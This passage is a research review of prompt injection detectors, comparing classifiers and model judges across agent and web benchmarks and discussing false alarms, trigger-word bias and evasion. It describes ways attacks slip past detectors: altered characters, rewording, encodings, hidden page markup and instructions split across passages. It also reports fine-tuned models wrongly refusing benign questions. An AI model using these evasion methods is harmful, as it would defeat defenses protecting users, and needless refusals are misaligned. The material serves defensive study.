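Fomin also tested three existing tools on indirect attacks hidden in emails, tables and code. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of them, Llama Guard 3 caught 27.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to act as a judge, caught 7.1%. Their false-positive rates were 0.4%, 3.0% and 4.4%, respectively.

These figures are low partly because of what the tools are designed to detect. Llama Guard checks for harmful content and Prompt Guard 2 for explicit attempts to override instructions, so neither should flag an injected request for a harmless task. The judge's result depended heavily on its prompt. In a test of four prompts on a smaller sample, the same Llama model caught between 11% and 93% of the indirect attacks. The prompt that reached 93% also flagged 91% of BIPIA's benign emails, too many for practical use.

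Fomin's Llama probe caught 66.7% of the indirect attacks without being trained on that dataset, but its false positive rate was 6.8%. At Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5%, far less than Prompt Guard 2. The probe is therefore better only if more false alarms are acceptable.

### Different winners on different tests

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) at the University of Nottingham examined whether the detector that performs best on one collection of text also performs best on others. They trained several kinds of detector on one small collection and tested each on three others. The simplest detector counts words and word pairs, giving more weight to rarer ones. Two others are fine-tuned encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

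Each cell below gives the macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign texts, followed by the TPR at 1% FPR. The figures are averages over three random splits of the training collection.

| Test texts | Word counts | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training collection | 0.60, 28% | 0.95, 55% | 0.93, 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.50, 11% | 0.75, 44% | 0.75, 34% |
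| Injections and benign lookalikes (NotInject) | 0.81, 23% | 0.64, 11% | 0.73, 35% |
| Qualifire's injection benchmark | 0.67, 4% | 0.64, 10% | 0.64, 10% |

The word counter was by far the worst of the three on familiar text, but it had the highest macro-F1 on the third test. Akinrele and Gowda think the injections in that test share a distinctive vocabulary, which a word count can pick up. When they gave the word counter an extra list of typical attack phrases, its macro-F1 on that test fell from 0.81 to 0.62, presumably because the benign lookalikes contain the same phrases.

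The choice of threshold also changes the ranking. On the third test, the word counter scores best on macro-F1, but DeBERTa does best at a 1% FPR. DeBERTa's lead is uncertain because the test has only 339 benign prompts, so a 1% FPR means about three false alarms. Its 35% score also had a standard deviation of 19 points across the three splits.

All these detectors learned from only 694 prompts, and two of the three sources contained harmful requests rather than injections, so poor results on injections are unsurprising. A serious product trains on far more data. But LLM Guard, which the researchers did not retrain, showed the same instability. Its macro-F1 was 0.72 on the Qualifire benchmark, close to the best of any detector they tried, but 0.45 on the test with benign lookalikes, where it caught no attacks at a 1% FPR.

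### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Liu tested fifteen downloadable detectors and two language model judges on the text that an agent's detector would have to screen. Fomin couldn't run Prompt Guard 2 on InjecAgent because that detector doesn't accept an agent's tool definitions. Liu avoided this problem by giving each detector only the text that a tool returned.

AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the 339 outputs, which were certain to be benign because nobody had planted anything in the simulated accounts. Liu then put an attack in every place that an attacker could write to, ran the same calls again, and labeled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version.

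Liu first tried the simpler method of searching the outputs for the attack text. But AgentDojo inserts new line breaks when it formats an output, so the search missed one of the attacks and labeled every output containing it as benign. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have seemed to raise false alarms.

The second source was τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Its authors, tools and formatting differ from AgentDojo's. Its correct tool calls produced 1,533 clean outputs, but it contains no attacks, so Liu appended instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which a seller on a real marketplace might control. The third source was BIPIA, with attacks inserted into emails, tables and programming answers.

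The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors and both judges. The detection columns give the TPR at 1% FPR. The last three columns give results on clean tool outputs at each detector's default threshold. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any output the task needs.

| Detector | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA | FPR, AgentDojo | AgentDojo tasks stopped | FPR, τ-bench |
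|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% |
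| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| Judge, Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | – | – | 4.4% |
| Judge, Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | – | – | 5.4% |

A team that chose its detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Prismor and Sheltron nearly swap ranks between the two agent benchmarks.

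Liu measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of detector pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. A tau of 0.28 means that the two benchmarks rank about 64% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. None of the three correlations is statistically significant, but with only fifteen detectors, the test could easily miss a modest real correlation.

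Changing only the wording of the attack had much less effect. Liu repeated the AgentDojo test with five other attack templates, and every detector in the table did better, by at most about 10 points.

On both agent benchmarks, the judges caught fewer injections than Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender did. The Llama 3.1 judge can't have memorized AgentDojo, because its training data ends six months before the benchmark's release. Memorization is a possible concern with PromptArmor's much better results. The Llama judge's 55.3% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%, because a few benign outputs with high scores largely determine its threshold.

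### False alarms carry over better

The ranking by false-positive rate was far more stable. Tau between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, so about 83% of pairs of detectors were in the same order on both. A developer can therefore learn something about a detector's false alarms on one agent from its false alarms on another, but not the exact rate. Prismor's was 6.5% on one benchmark and 46.2% on the other.

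False-positive rates on ordinary prose poorly predicted those on tool outputs. Protect AI's second classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean tool outputs, which contained no instructions that could be mistaken for an injection. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a banking tool's confirmation that it had updated the user's password. JasperLS was the worst of the fifteen detectors, with false-positive rates of 78.5% on AgentDojo and 93.1% on τ-bench.

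Formatting caused many of these errors. AgentDojo puts a label in front of each value in the records it returns. When Liu deleted the labels, PIGuard's FPR on the benign outputs from the attack test fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its TPR stayed about the same. Removing tables, badges and links from software README files cut its FPR on those files from 24.6% to 5.6%. A developer can make such changes for free. PIGuard still isn't a good detector for agents, though, because it caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% FPR even with the labels removed.

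### Attack strings and the form of the input

Liu then searched the training data of the two detectors whose developers had published enough of it. PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 examples from BIPIA, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the benchmark's training half. It contains no attacks from the test half, which is the only half used in Liu's main results. PIGuard caught 97.9% of BIPIA's injections on both halves together and 95.1% on the test half alone.

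So PIGuard hadn't simply memorized the attacks it caught. But it was trained on one half of a benchmark and tested on the other, and both halves had the same kinds of attack inserted in the same ways into the same kinds of email and table. This is standard practice, but it is also the random split described in the invented example above, and it gave PIGuard the best score of any detector on BIPIA.

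PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short standalone prompts rather than inside tool outputs. Liu could therefore check whether training on an attack helps a detector find it inside a tool output. In the τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those it hadn't. Only nine attacks were new to it, so the small difference isn't meaningful, but a large benefit from training on the attacks would probably have been visible.

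Horizon-Labs, by contrast, led on both agent benchmarks even though the training datasets that Liu searched contained none of the benchmarks' attack strings. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and that having seen the attack strings matters much less.

The comparison within PIGuard is good evidence for the second half of that conclusion. The first half has weaker support, because Horizon-Labs also differs from the older classifiers in its encoder, its size and the length of text it can process. There are also exceptions. Sheltron was trained for agents but caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, and Meta doesn't mention training it for agents. Prismor also did well on AgentDojo, which Liu attributes to the attacks openly addressing the model and resembling the direct injections in older datasets.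 The same explanation may apply to Prompt Guard 2. A more controlled experiment would be to train the same classifier twice on the same attacks, once as short prompts and once inside tool outputs.

Both searches looked only for exact copies, so they could have missed paraphrases. For the other thirteen detectors, the developers haven't published enough training data for anyone to check.

### Which goals the detectors miss

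All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA's attacks have more varied goals, and Liu broke the results down by type, again at a 1% FPR. Injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task, like the caterer's limerick, were the hardest to catch. PIGuard, which had been trained on similar injections, caught 93% of them. Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other detector or judge in the breakdown caught more than 20%. Prompt Guard 1's second place makes sense, since it still had the broad "injection" label that Meta later dropped.

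For other goals, the detectors missed different attacks. Sheltron caught 87% of attacks that change how the model answers the user's own question, for instance by making it reply in Base64, but only 16% of one group of attacks on code. The Qwen judge caught 1% of the attacks on the answer and 61% of those code attacks. Liu prompted it to check for unrequested actions or tasks, and a strange answer to the user's own question may not count as either. A broader prompt might catch more attacks, probably with more false alarms, but Liu tried only this one.

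### What would settle the question

Liu's study is the closest test so far of what an agent's detector has to do, but both agent environments are simulations with tidy, synthetic records. Web pages and the output of real business software are messier, and the results for PIGuard show how much formatting can matter. Liu also chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench, and placing them elsewhere might favor different detectors. The attacks were fixed, so the detection rates are upper bounds on how often the detectors would catch an attacker who adapts. The study included no commercial services. Liu is the sole author and used Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. The code is public, and a replication would be useful.

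A company can get a better answer for its own agent by logging the agent's tool outputs for a few weeks. Someone would have to check the texts a detector flags, because real logs, unlike a replay, may already contain an attack. The company could then insert attacks into copies of the logged outputs, in places where an outsider could write, and measure the TPR at a 1% FPR. If several companies did this with the same detectors and got similar rankings, that would be strong evidence that detection carries over to new text.

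The developers would also have to disclose their training data, or nobody could tell whether the text was new to the detector. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) partly discloses this for its guard model. It reports that the training data overlapped with some of the test sets, and it gives new scores without the affected items. On one set of attacks, the TPR fell from 80.6% to 78.4% after the model's developers removed an entire contaminated category. They couldn't make the same correction for competing products, so their comparison with those products remains uncertain.

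Real attacks are becoming easier to obtain. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, each pair made up of an attacked page and a control, and 32,187 of the pairs use injections found on production websites. *BrowseSafe++* also tested general-purpose models prompted to act as detectors, and even the best one flagged 14% to 15% of the benign pages.

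## Can false alarms be kept low enough?

Suppose that one text in 10,000 contains an injection, and that a detector catches 90% of injections at a 1% FPR. In a million texts, it would catch 90 of the 100 injections and raise 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 texts. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and checking them all at one minute each would take about 168 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009% while the detector still caught 90% of injections.

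Now suppose that an agent reads 20 tool outputs to finish a task, and that a single alarm stops the task. If the errors are independent, a 1% FPR on each output stops 18% of harmless tasks:

P(task stopped) = 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

An FPR of 0.1% would stop 2% of tasks, and 0.05% would stop 1%.

False alarms tend to cluster in the same tasks, so they stop slightly fewer tasks than they would if they were independent. AgentDojo's tasks need about 3.5 tool outputs on average, and PIGuard flagged 29.5% of clean outputs. If every task had 3.5 outputs and the errors were independent, that rate would stop about 71% of tasks, but Liu measured 60%.

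### Trigger words and NotInject

Many false alarms come from over-defense. In a typical training set, a word such as "ignore" appears far more often in attacks than in benign text, so a classifier can reduce its loss by treating the word itself as evidence of an attack. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) tested this with a programmer's question, "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" Protect AI's second classifier put most of its attention on "ignore" and labeled the question an injection.

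Li and Liu built the NotInject test set to measure this bias. They ranked words by frequency in benign texts and in attacks, and looked for words that ranked much higher in attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words that had little to do with attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and the researchers checked them by hand. The set has 339 sentences, 113 for each number of these words, and includes everyday questions, technical queries and some text in Chinese and Russian.

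The table shows the share of benign texts that each detector flagged. The second and last columns come from PINT, Lakera's private benchmark.

| Detector | PINT, benign | NotInject, one word | NotInject, two words | NotInject, three words | PINT attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 82.9% | 94.7% | 92.9% | 96.5% | 98.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 53.1% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Protect AI v2 | 2.8% | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 88.5% |
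| Lakera Guard | 0.8% | 9.7% | 7.1% | 20.4% | 96.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 2.7% | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% | 92.2% |
| PIGuard | 4.6% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 18.6% | 86.4% |

Protect AI's classifier shows the effect of trigger words most clearly. Its accuracy on benign text fell from 97.2% on PINT to 56.6% on NotInject. Deepset's classifier did worse on NotInject, but it also flagged most ordinary text, so trigger words explain few of its false alarms. Li and Liu compare these accuracies with 50% for random guessing, which is a poor baseline because every sentence in NotInject is benign, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 came close to that score but missed most attacks.

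### How PIGuard's developers reduced the bias

PIGuard, which Li and Liu first released as InjecGuard, is a DeBERTa classifier. They trained it on about 61,000 benign texts and 16,000 injections, including 435 that GPT-4o-mini wrote in 17 formats, such as spreadsheets and log files. Adding these formats raised the share of attacks caught from 70% to 76%, but it also made the classifier flag more harmless text, and accuracy on NotInject fell from 75% to 64%.

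The correction has three steps:

1. Run the trained classifier on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token it flags reveals a bias.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini write benign sentences that contain random combinations of one to three of these tokens.
3. Add the sentences to the training data and train the classifier again from scratch. (Fine-tuning the existing classifier instead raised NotInject accuracy only to 68%.)

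Li and Liu call the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". The next table shows what happened as they generated more sentences.

| Generated sentences | NotInject accuracy | Accuracy on other benign text | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 74.6% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 92.6% | 86.0% | 71.1% |

With up to 1,000 sentences, the method reduced false alarms without causing more missed attacks. Beyond that, fewer false alarms meant more missed attacks. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same tests, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

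A larger weakness of the NotInject score is that PIGuard, though not trained on NotInject itself, was trained on text made in nearly the same way. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the corrective training sentences, from the same prompt and with the same one-, two- and three-word settings. On PINT's hard negatives, which Lakera wrote, the corrective training raised accuracy only from 87.9% to 91.2%. It also did not remove other shortcuts, as PIGuard's many false alarms on tool outputs show.

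### Position, trigger words and topic

Li and colleagues, who ran the test with two exam questions, tried to isolate three shortcuts: a text's position in the prompt, words common in attacks, and unfamiliar topics. All their test inputs were harmless.

The Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused the second question 90% of the time, but the prompt format may explain this better than the question's position does. The Llama prompt puts the second question in the slot that StruQ reserves for data, and StruQ trains models to disregard instructions there. The refusals were still errors, because the system prompt told the model to answer both questions.

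The Mistral prompt puts both questions in one slot, so it is a cleaner test. A Mistral model trained with SecAlign failed to answer the first question 1.1% of the time and the second 89.6% of the time. With StruQ, the rates were 2.4% and 62.2%. This is good evidence of position bias in fine-tuned chat models. The study did not run the position test on a detector, though detectors learn from similar data.

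The test of trigger words did include detectors. The table gives the share of benign texts flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts | NotInject, three trigger words | Same sentences without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues report that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure appears to come from the first two columns of results, but those compare different texts, and one set has three trigger words per sentence. The last two columns are better evidence because they compare the same sentences with and without the trigger words. Deleting the trigger words removed more than half of Protect AI's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard 2's, but less than a fifth of Lakera Guard's. Something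 else about these sentences must have set off Lakera Guard, and the gaps left by the deleted words may have contributed.

Lakera Guard had flagged only 20.4% of the same three-word sentences in 2024. Lakera may have changed the product, or the researchers may have used a stricter setting. Deepset's classifier, whose weights are fixed, also scored differently in the two studies, so the researchers probably didn't run all the tools the same way in both.

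The evidence on topics is weaker. Llama 3's average accuracy on three exams in science, general knowledge and mathematics fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ training, and Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 10.1% with SecAlign training. But the study has no comparison with familiar topics, and most of its averages match those from the position test, so they may not be separate evidence.

### Detection at very low false-positive rates

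In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that the rarity of attacks should determine how researchers score detectors. They consider both application developers, who screen only their own applications' requests, and model providers, who screen everything, including a huge volume of ordinary chat, where users have little reason to attack themselves. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any provider would deploy a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use, roughly the share Prompt Guard 1 blocked at its default threshold in their test.

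They therefore measured detection at four false-positive rates, down to 0.05%. Their detector is Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 20,000 examples, about half of them benign. They also trained a DeBERTa version to compare with other small classifiers. The roughly 24,000 test texts came from different datasets than the training texts, and the attacks used different phrases to introduce the injected task.

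| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.5% | TPR at 0.1% | TPR at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, Llama 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| PIGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

In the example of a million texts, the Llama version would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones at a 1% FPR. At 0.05%, it would raise about 48 true alarms and 500 false ones. The lower FPR halves the true alarms and removes 95% of the false ones, but false alarms still outnumber true ones by about ten to one. The DeBERTa version would detect nothing at 0.05% because no usable threshold gives an FPR that low.

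Training data matters as well as size, since the DeBERTa version beat the older classifiers of similar size at every FPR except the lowest. Results at the lowest rates are imprecise, because an FPR of 0.05% means at most a dozen false alarms in this test. At that rate, a model trained on a quarter of the data did slightly better than the full version. Jacob and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the test data, which they acknowledge was a mistake. The benchmark leaves out tool calls, so these figures may not carry over to agents.

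### Benign text that contains instructions

Some false alarms are mistakes under any definition of injection, because the flagged text isn't meant to direct the model. Examples are PIGuard's alarm about the message confirming a new password and an alarm about the programmer's warning.

Recipes and manuals contain instructions addressed to a cook or a technician. Flagging a recipe is a false alarm if the detector is supposed to find instructions aimed at the model, but it is correct if an injection means any instruction in untrusted data, which is close to what PIShield looks for. Zou and colleagues concede that the distinction between benign and malicious instructions is often ambiguous.

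A README's setup steps may be meant for a coding agent as well as a person, so whether an alarm is a mistake depends on the user's request. But most of PIGuard's alarms about READMEs were plain mistakes that disappeared when the markup was removed.

Emails often ask the recipient to do something, such as send a report by Friday. Liu told the language model judges not to flag ordinary requests between people or text that only describes a procedure. That instruction probably prevents many false alarms, but it also exempts an injection that poses as a colleague's request, like the email about a reorganization that fooled ChatGPT.

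A security article that quotes an attack is the hardest case. Its author isn't trying to hijack anyone's assistant, so an alarm is false if injection is defined by intent. But a model might obey the quoted instruction, with the same effect as a real injection. A company might reasonably want the alarm, even though a benchmark would count it as an error.

Benchmarks also differ in how they label chat messages. Jacob and colleagues treat everything a user types directly into a chatbot as free of injection, because there is no application prompt to subvert. A product that also detects jailbreaks would flag some of those messages by design. Part of its FPR on such a benchmark would therefore come from a difference in definition, which training could not remove without changing what the product is meant to detect.

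### Conflicting reports on Prompt Guard 2

Liu found that Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms on tool outputs. But Addagada, who develops a competing classifier, reports that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 96% of the benign prompts in AgentHarm and 98% of the benign messages in ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

The two studies counted alarms on different kinds of text. In Liu's study, the larger model raised two alarms on 339 records from AgentDojo and none on 1,533 from τ-bench. Addagada's study used 208 AgentHarm prompts, which were requests to an agent. But this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because Li and colleagues found that Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 7.4% of ordinary benign prompts.

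Other results in Addagada's paper look odd. Prompt Guard 2 should let through a harmful request that doesn't try to override any instructions. Yet Addagada reports that it caught more of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a test set for moderation, than the competing classifier did. Reversing a label or using the wrong model could produce this pattern.

The figures look much more like Prompt Guard 1's. In Li and Liu's test, that model flagged 93% of the benign prompts in WildGuard, another moderation dataset, probably because the test counted its broad injection label as a flag. Jacob and colleagues found that the model gave this label even to "hello!" The model address Addagada cites also differs from the one Liu used. None of this proves a mix-up, but anyone with access to Prompt Guard 2 could check by running it on the 208 prompts.

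Addagada's own classifier flagged none of those prompts, but that result is doubtful too, because up to 81% of the 208 test prompts may have matches in its training data. The paper reports 169 matches and describes the overlap as 0.22%, which is their share of the 76,204 training examples.

Liu's near-zero false alarm rate is more credible, but it applies to tidy records that rarely contain words like "ignore". Prompt Guard 2 will probably raise more false alarms on messages that people write. Its low rate also depends on Meta's narrow definition of an attack.

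### Remedies and what they cost

A company can set a separate threshold for each source of text, using benign examples from its own logs. One threshold may not be enough because a detector's FPR can vary by source. Jacob and colleagues trained a version of their detector without chat messages and set its threshold to give a 0.05% FPR on application text. At that threshold, it flagged 0.32% of chat messages. A version trained on both kinds of text flagged only 0.06% of chat messages, but it caught 53.7% of injections in application text, while the version trained without chat caught 70.9%. An application developer who never screens chat is better off with the version trained without it.

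Setting a separate threshold for each source requires a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a source's false positive rate is below 0.05%, a company needs about 6,000 benign texts from that source without a single false alarm. The threshold will also be highest for the source whose benign text most resembles attacks, so an attacker who can choose where to plant an injection has a reason to choose that source.

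Removing markup takes little work, but if the detector reads a cleaned copy while the agent reads the original, the detector will miss any instruction in the removed part. Giving the cleaned copy to both avoids this, but removes links or table structure that the agent may need. Cleaning also didn't fix Protect AI's second classifier, which still caught only 13.2% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false positive rate after Liu removed the labels.

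Telling a detector where the text came from can help more, if its developer trained it to use that information. When Liu told Sheltron that τ-bench's outputs were tool results, Sheltron's false positive rate at the default threshold fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of attacks it detected rose from 92.3% to 95.2% on τ-bench but fell from 30.3% to 20.1% on AgentDojo.

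A slow model can reduce false alarms by checking only the texts that the first detector flagged. Suppose a language model judge clears 95% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5% of the true ones. In the example of a million texts, the false alarms fall from 9,999 to 500 and the true alarms from 90 to about 86. At the 7.9 seconds per text that Li and Liu measured for GPT-4o, processing the 10,089 flagged texts takes 22 hours, compared with 91 days for all one million.

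The 95% is an optimistic assumption, because the first detector has already misclassified every harmless text that reaches the judge. GPT-4o flagged 13% of NotInject's harmless sentences, about the same as PIGuard. The detector and the judge may well both flag a security article that quotes an attack. The second check also creates a new opening for attackers, since an attack that the first detector catches will still reach the agent if the judge wrongly clears it.

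## Do detectors hold when attacks are disguised or translated?

Many detectors miss far more injections when someone alters the characters or rewords the text, but the increase varies widely between detectors. There is much less evidence on translated attacks, and almost none for most languages.

Disguised attacks exploit differences between the detector and the model it protects, which are usually trained separately. Their tokenizers may split the same characters differently. A familiar word with one odd character in it can break into fragments that were rare in a small classifier's training data, while a large model trained on more misspelled text still recognizes the word. One system may convert look-alike characters to standard ones before passing the text to its model, while the other doesn't. The larger model may also be able to process a language or an encoding that the detector can't.

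A disguised or translated attack works only if the protected model can still interpret the instruction. Text too garbled for either the detector or the protected model to interpret gets past the detector but doesn't hijack the protected model, so studies that count only the detector's misses can overstate the danger.

### Altered characters and reworded text

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), from Lancaster University and the security company Mindgard, tested both kinds of change in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. They used 12 ways of changing characters and eight programs that alter the words with the most influence on a detector's verdict. These programs use the detector's responses, so that part of the test is somewhat adaptive. The table shows the average share of injections that each detector missed.

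| Detector | Original text | Altered characters | Altered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 0.9% | 88.0% | 14.8% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 41.1% | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.2% | 70.4% | 2.8% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.9% | 20.3% | 67.9% |

Prompt Shields already missed 41% of the unaltered injections (first column), so altering the characters raised its miss rate by about 31 points, to 72%. The comparison is approximate because the rates for original text appear to come from a larger set that still included some jailbreaks. A sixth detector, from Nvidia, looks only for jailbreaks. It missed 13% of them unaltered, 73% with altered characters and 65% with altered words.

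Protect AI's second classifier withstood most character changes but not word changes, and Prompt Guard 1 did the reverse. However, Prompt Guard 1 may have caught the attacks with altered words by flagging nearly everything. The test had no benign texts to measure false alarms, and the researchers counted either of the model's attack labels as a flag. Under the same counting rule in the DataSentinel test, the model flagged most clean texts.

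Hackett and colleagues checked whether altered prompts still worked, but acknowledge that this needs more rigorous measurement. The table therefore shows how often detectors failed rather than how often an attacker would have succeeded.

Meta has since replaced Prompt Guard 1 with Prompt Guard 2, which has a hardened tokenizer to counter fragmented tokens and altered spacing, according to Chennabasappa and colleagues. Meta hasn't published a test that isolates the tokenizer's effect. Protect AI's second classifier was already the successor to its first. Microsoft can update Prompt Shields at any time, so the 2025 figures may not describe the current service.

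An attack's wording affects detection even when no program is searching for replacement words. Munirathinam ran a set of pattern rules on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of explicit overrides, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections that lacked override keywords. In a smaller test on 50 generated business documents, a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style caught none of the 30 paraphrased injections. Combined with the pattern rules and a third method, it caught 22. The reported scores imply about two false alarms on the 20 clean documents.

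### Encodings

*Broken-Token* (2025) describes the same mismatch for ciphers and other encodings, which guardrails often fail to recognize although the protected model can still read them. It proposes using the tokenizer itself to find such text:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

Tokenizers store common words and word parts as single tokens, so ordinary English averages about four characters per token. Encoded text contains few of these sequences, so it splits into shorter tokens. If a 400-character message takes 100 tokens and its encoded version, also 400 characters, takes 250, the average falls from 4 characters per token to 1.6.

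This check takes little compute and doesn't require the detector to decode anything. However, serial numbers, computer code and text in languages that the tokenizer's vocabulary covers poorly also split into many tokens. A threshold chosen using English text could flag a harmless email in Bangla, so developers would need to test it on each language the application accepts.

### Hidden markup and scattered instructions

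A web page can contain text that a browser never displays but an agent can read in the source. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could detect malicious instructions in 14,719 synthetic pages modeled on those a production browser agent had visited. Across more than 20 models, detection was good for instructions in hidden page elements and worst for instructions placed in visible text, particularly footers and table cells. An instruction hidden from people can be easier for a detector to find because its placement is unusual.

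The models' average balanced accuracy was 84.9% on attacks with explicit commands, 77.1% on attacks phrased as routine procedure and 74.6% on attacks that avoided all typical wording. The detection rate makes up half of balanced accuracy, so if the benign pages were the same for every style, the 10.3-point drop means the detection rate fell by about 21 points.

An attacker can also split an instruction across several passages. A classifier that scores each window separately never processes the parts together, so taking the highest score doesn't help if every part looks harmless. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's goal has a better chance of catching the attack. Little data exists on how well detectors handle split instructions. *BrowseSafe++* labels only 72 of its 38,675 attacked pages as cross-page placements and gives no separate detection rate for them.

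### From BrowseSafe to BrowseSafe++

The original BrowseSafe project also produced a detector for Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. The detector scored an F1 of 90.4% on the project's own test set, according to its model card. But the test attacks were synthetic, and each page was provided only as HTML source code. *BrowseSafe++* was designed to fix both problems.

Its researchers began with about 1.15 million pages that Perplexity's agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Either a language model classifier or one of 25 text patterns had marked each page as suspicious. After removing duplicates, they had three large models judge each page twice and kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of six votes for containing an injection. They left the injection's wording unchanged but rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy. For each page, they also made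 a control that was identical except for the injection. Further checks left 32,187 pairs from production websites, to which they added 6,488 from the original benchmark.

The pages come from 12 kinds of website. News sites and blogs make up 31% of them, followed by shared documents and forums, while checkout pages make up under 1%. The injections use 24 types of attack and appear in 18 kinds of location.

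This selection makes the attacks realistic but may leave out the best disguises, because the collection includes only injections that someone found. Only 17 examples are classified as encoded text, which could mean that real attackers rarely use encodings or that the filters missed them.

### Detection in each view of a page

Every page comes as HTML, simplified Markdown text, an accessibility tree (the page description that browsers provide to screen readers) and a screenshot. The researchers tested 16 existing models on the three text views of 9,175 pairs. They also trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a text detector with 0.8 billion parameters. The table gives TPR followed by FPR for seven of these detectors, with TPR calculated from the published accuracy, F1 and FPR.

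| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98%, 1.4% | 94%, 7.4% | 92%, 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97%, 14.3% | 97%, 15.1% | 96%, 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98%, 21.0% | 97%, 21.2% | 97%, 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98%, 22.7% | 98%, 19.2% | 98%, 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80%, 4.0% | 77%, 3.8% | 77%, 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98%, 66.9% | 94%, 68.7% | 98%, 71.1% |
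| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 1.4% | 16%, 6.5% | 14%, 4.7% |

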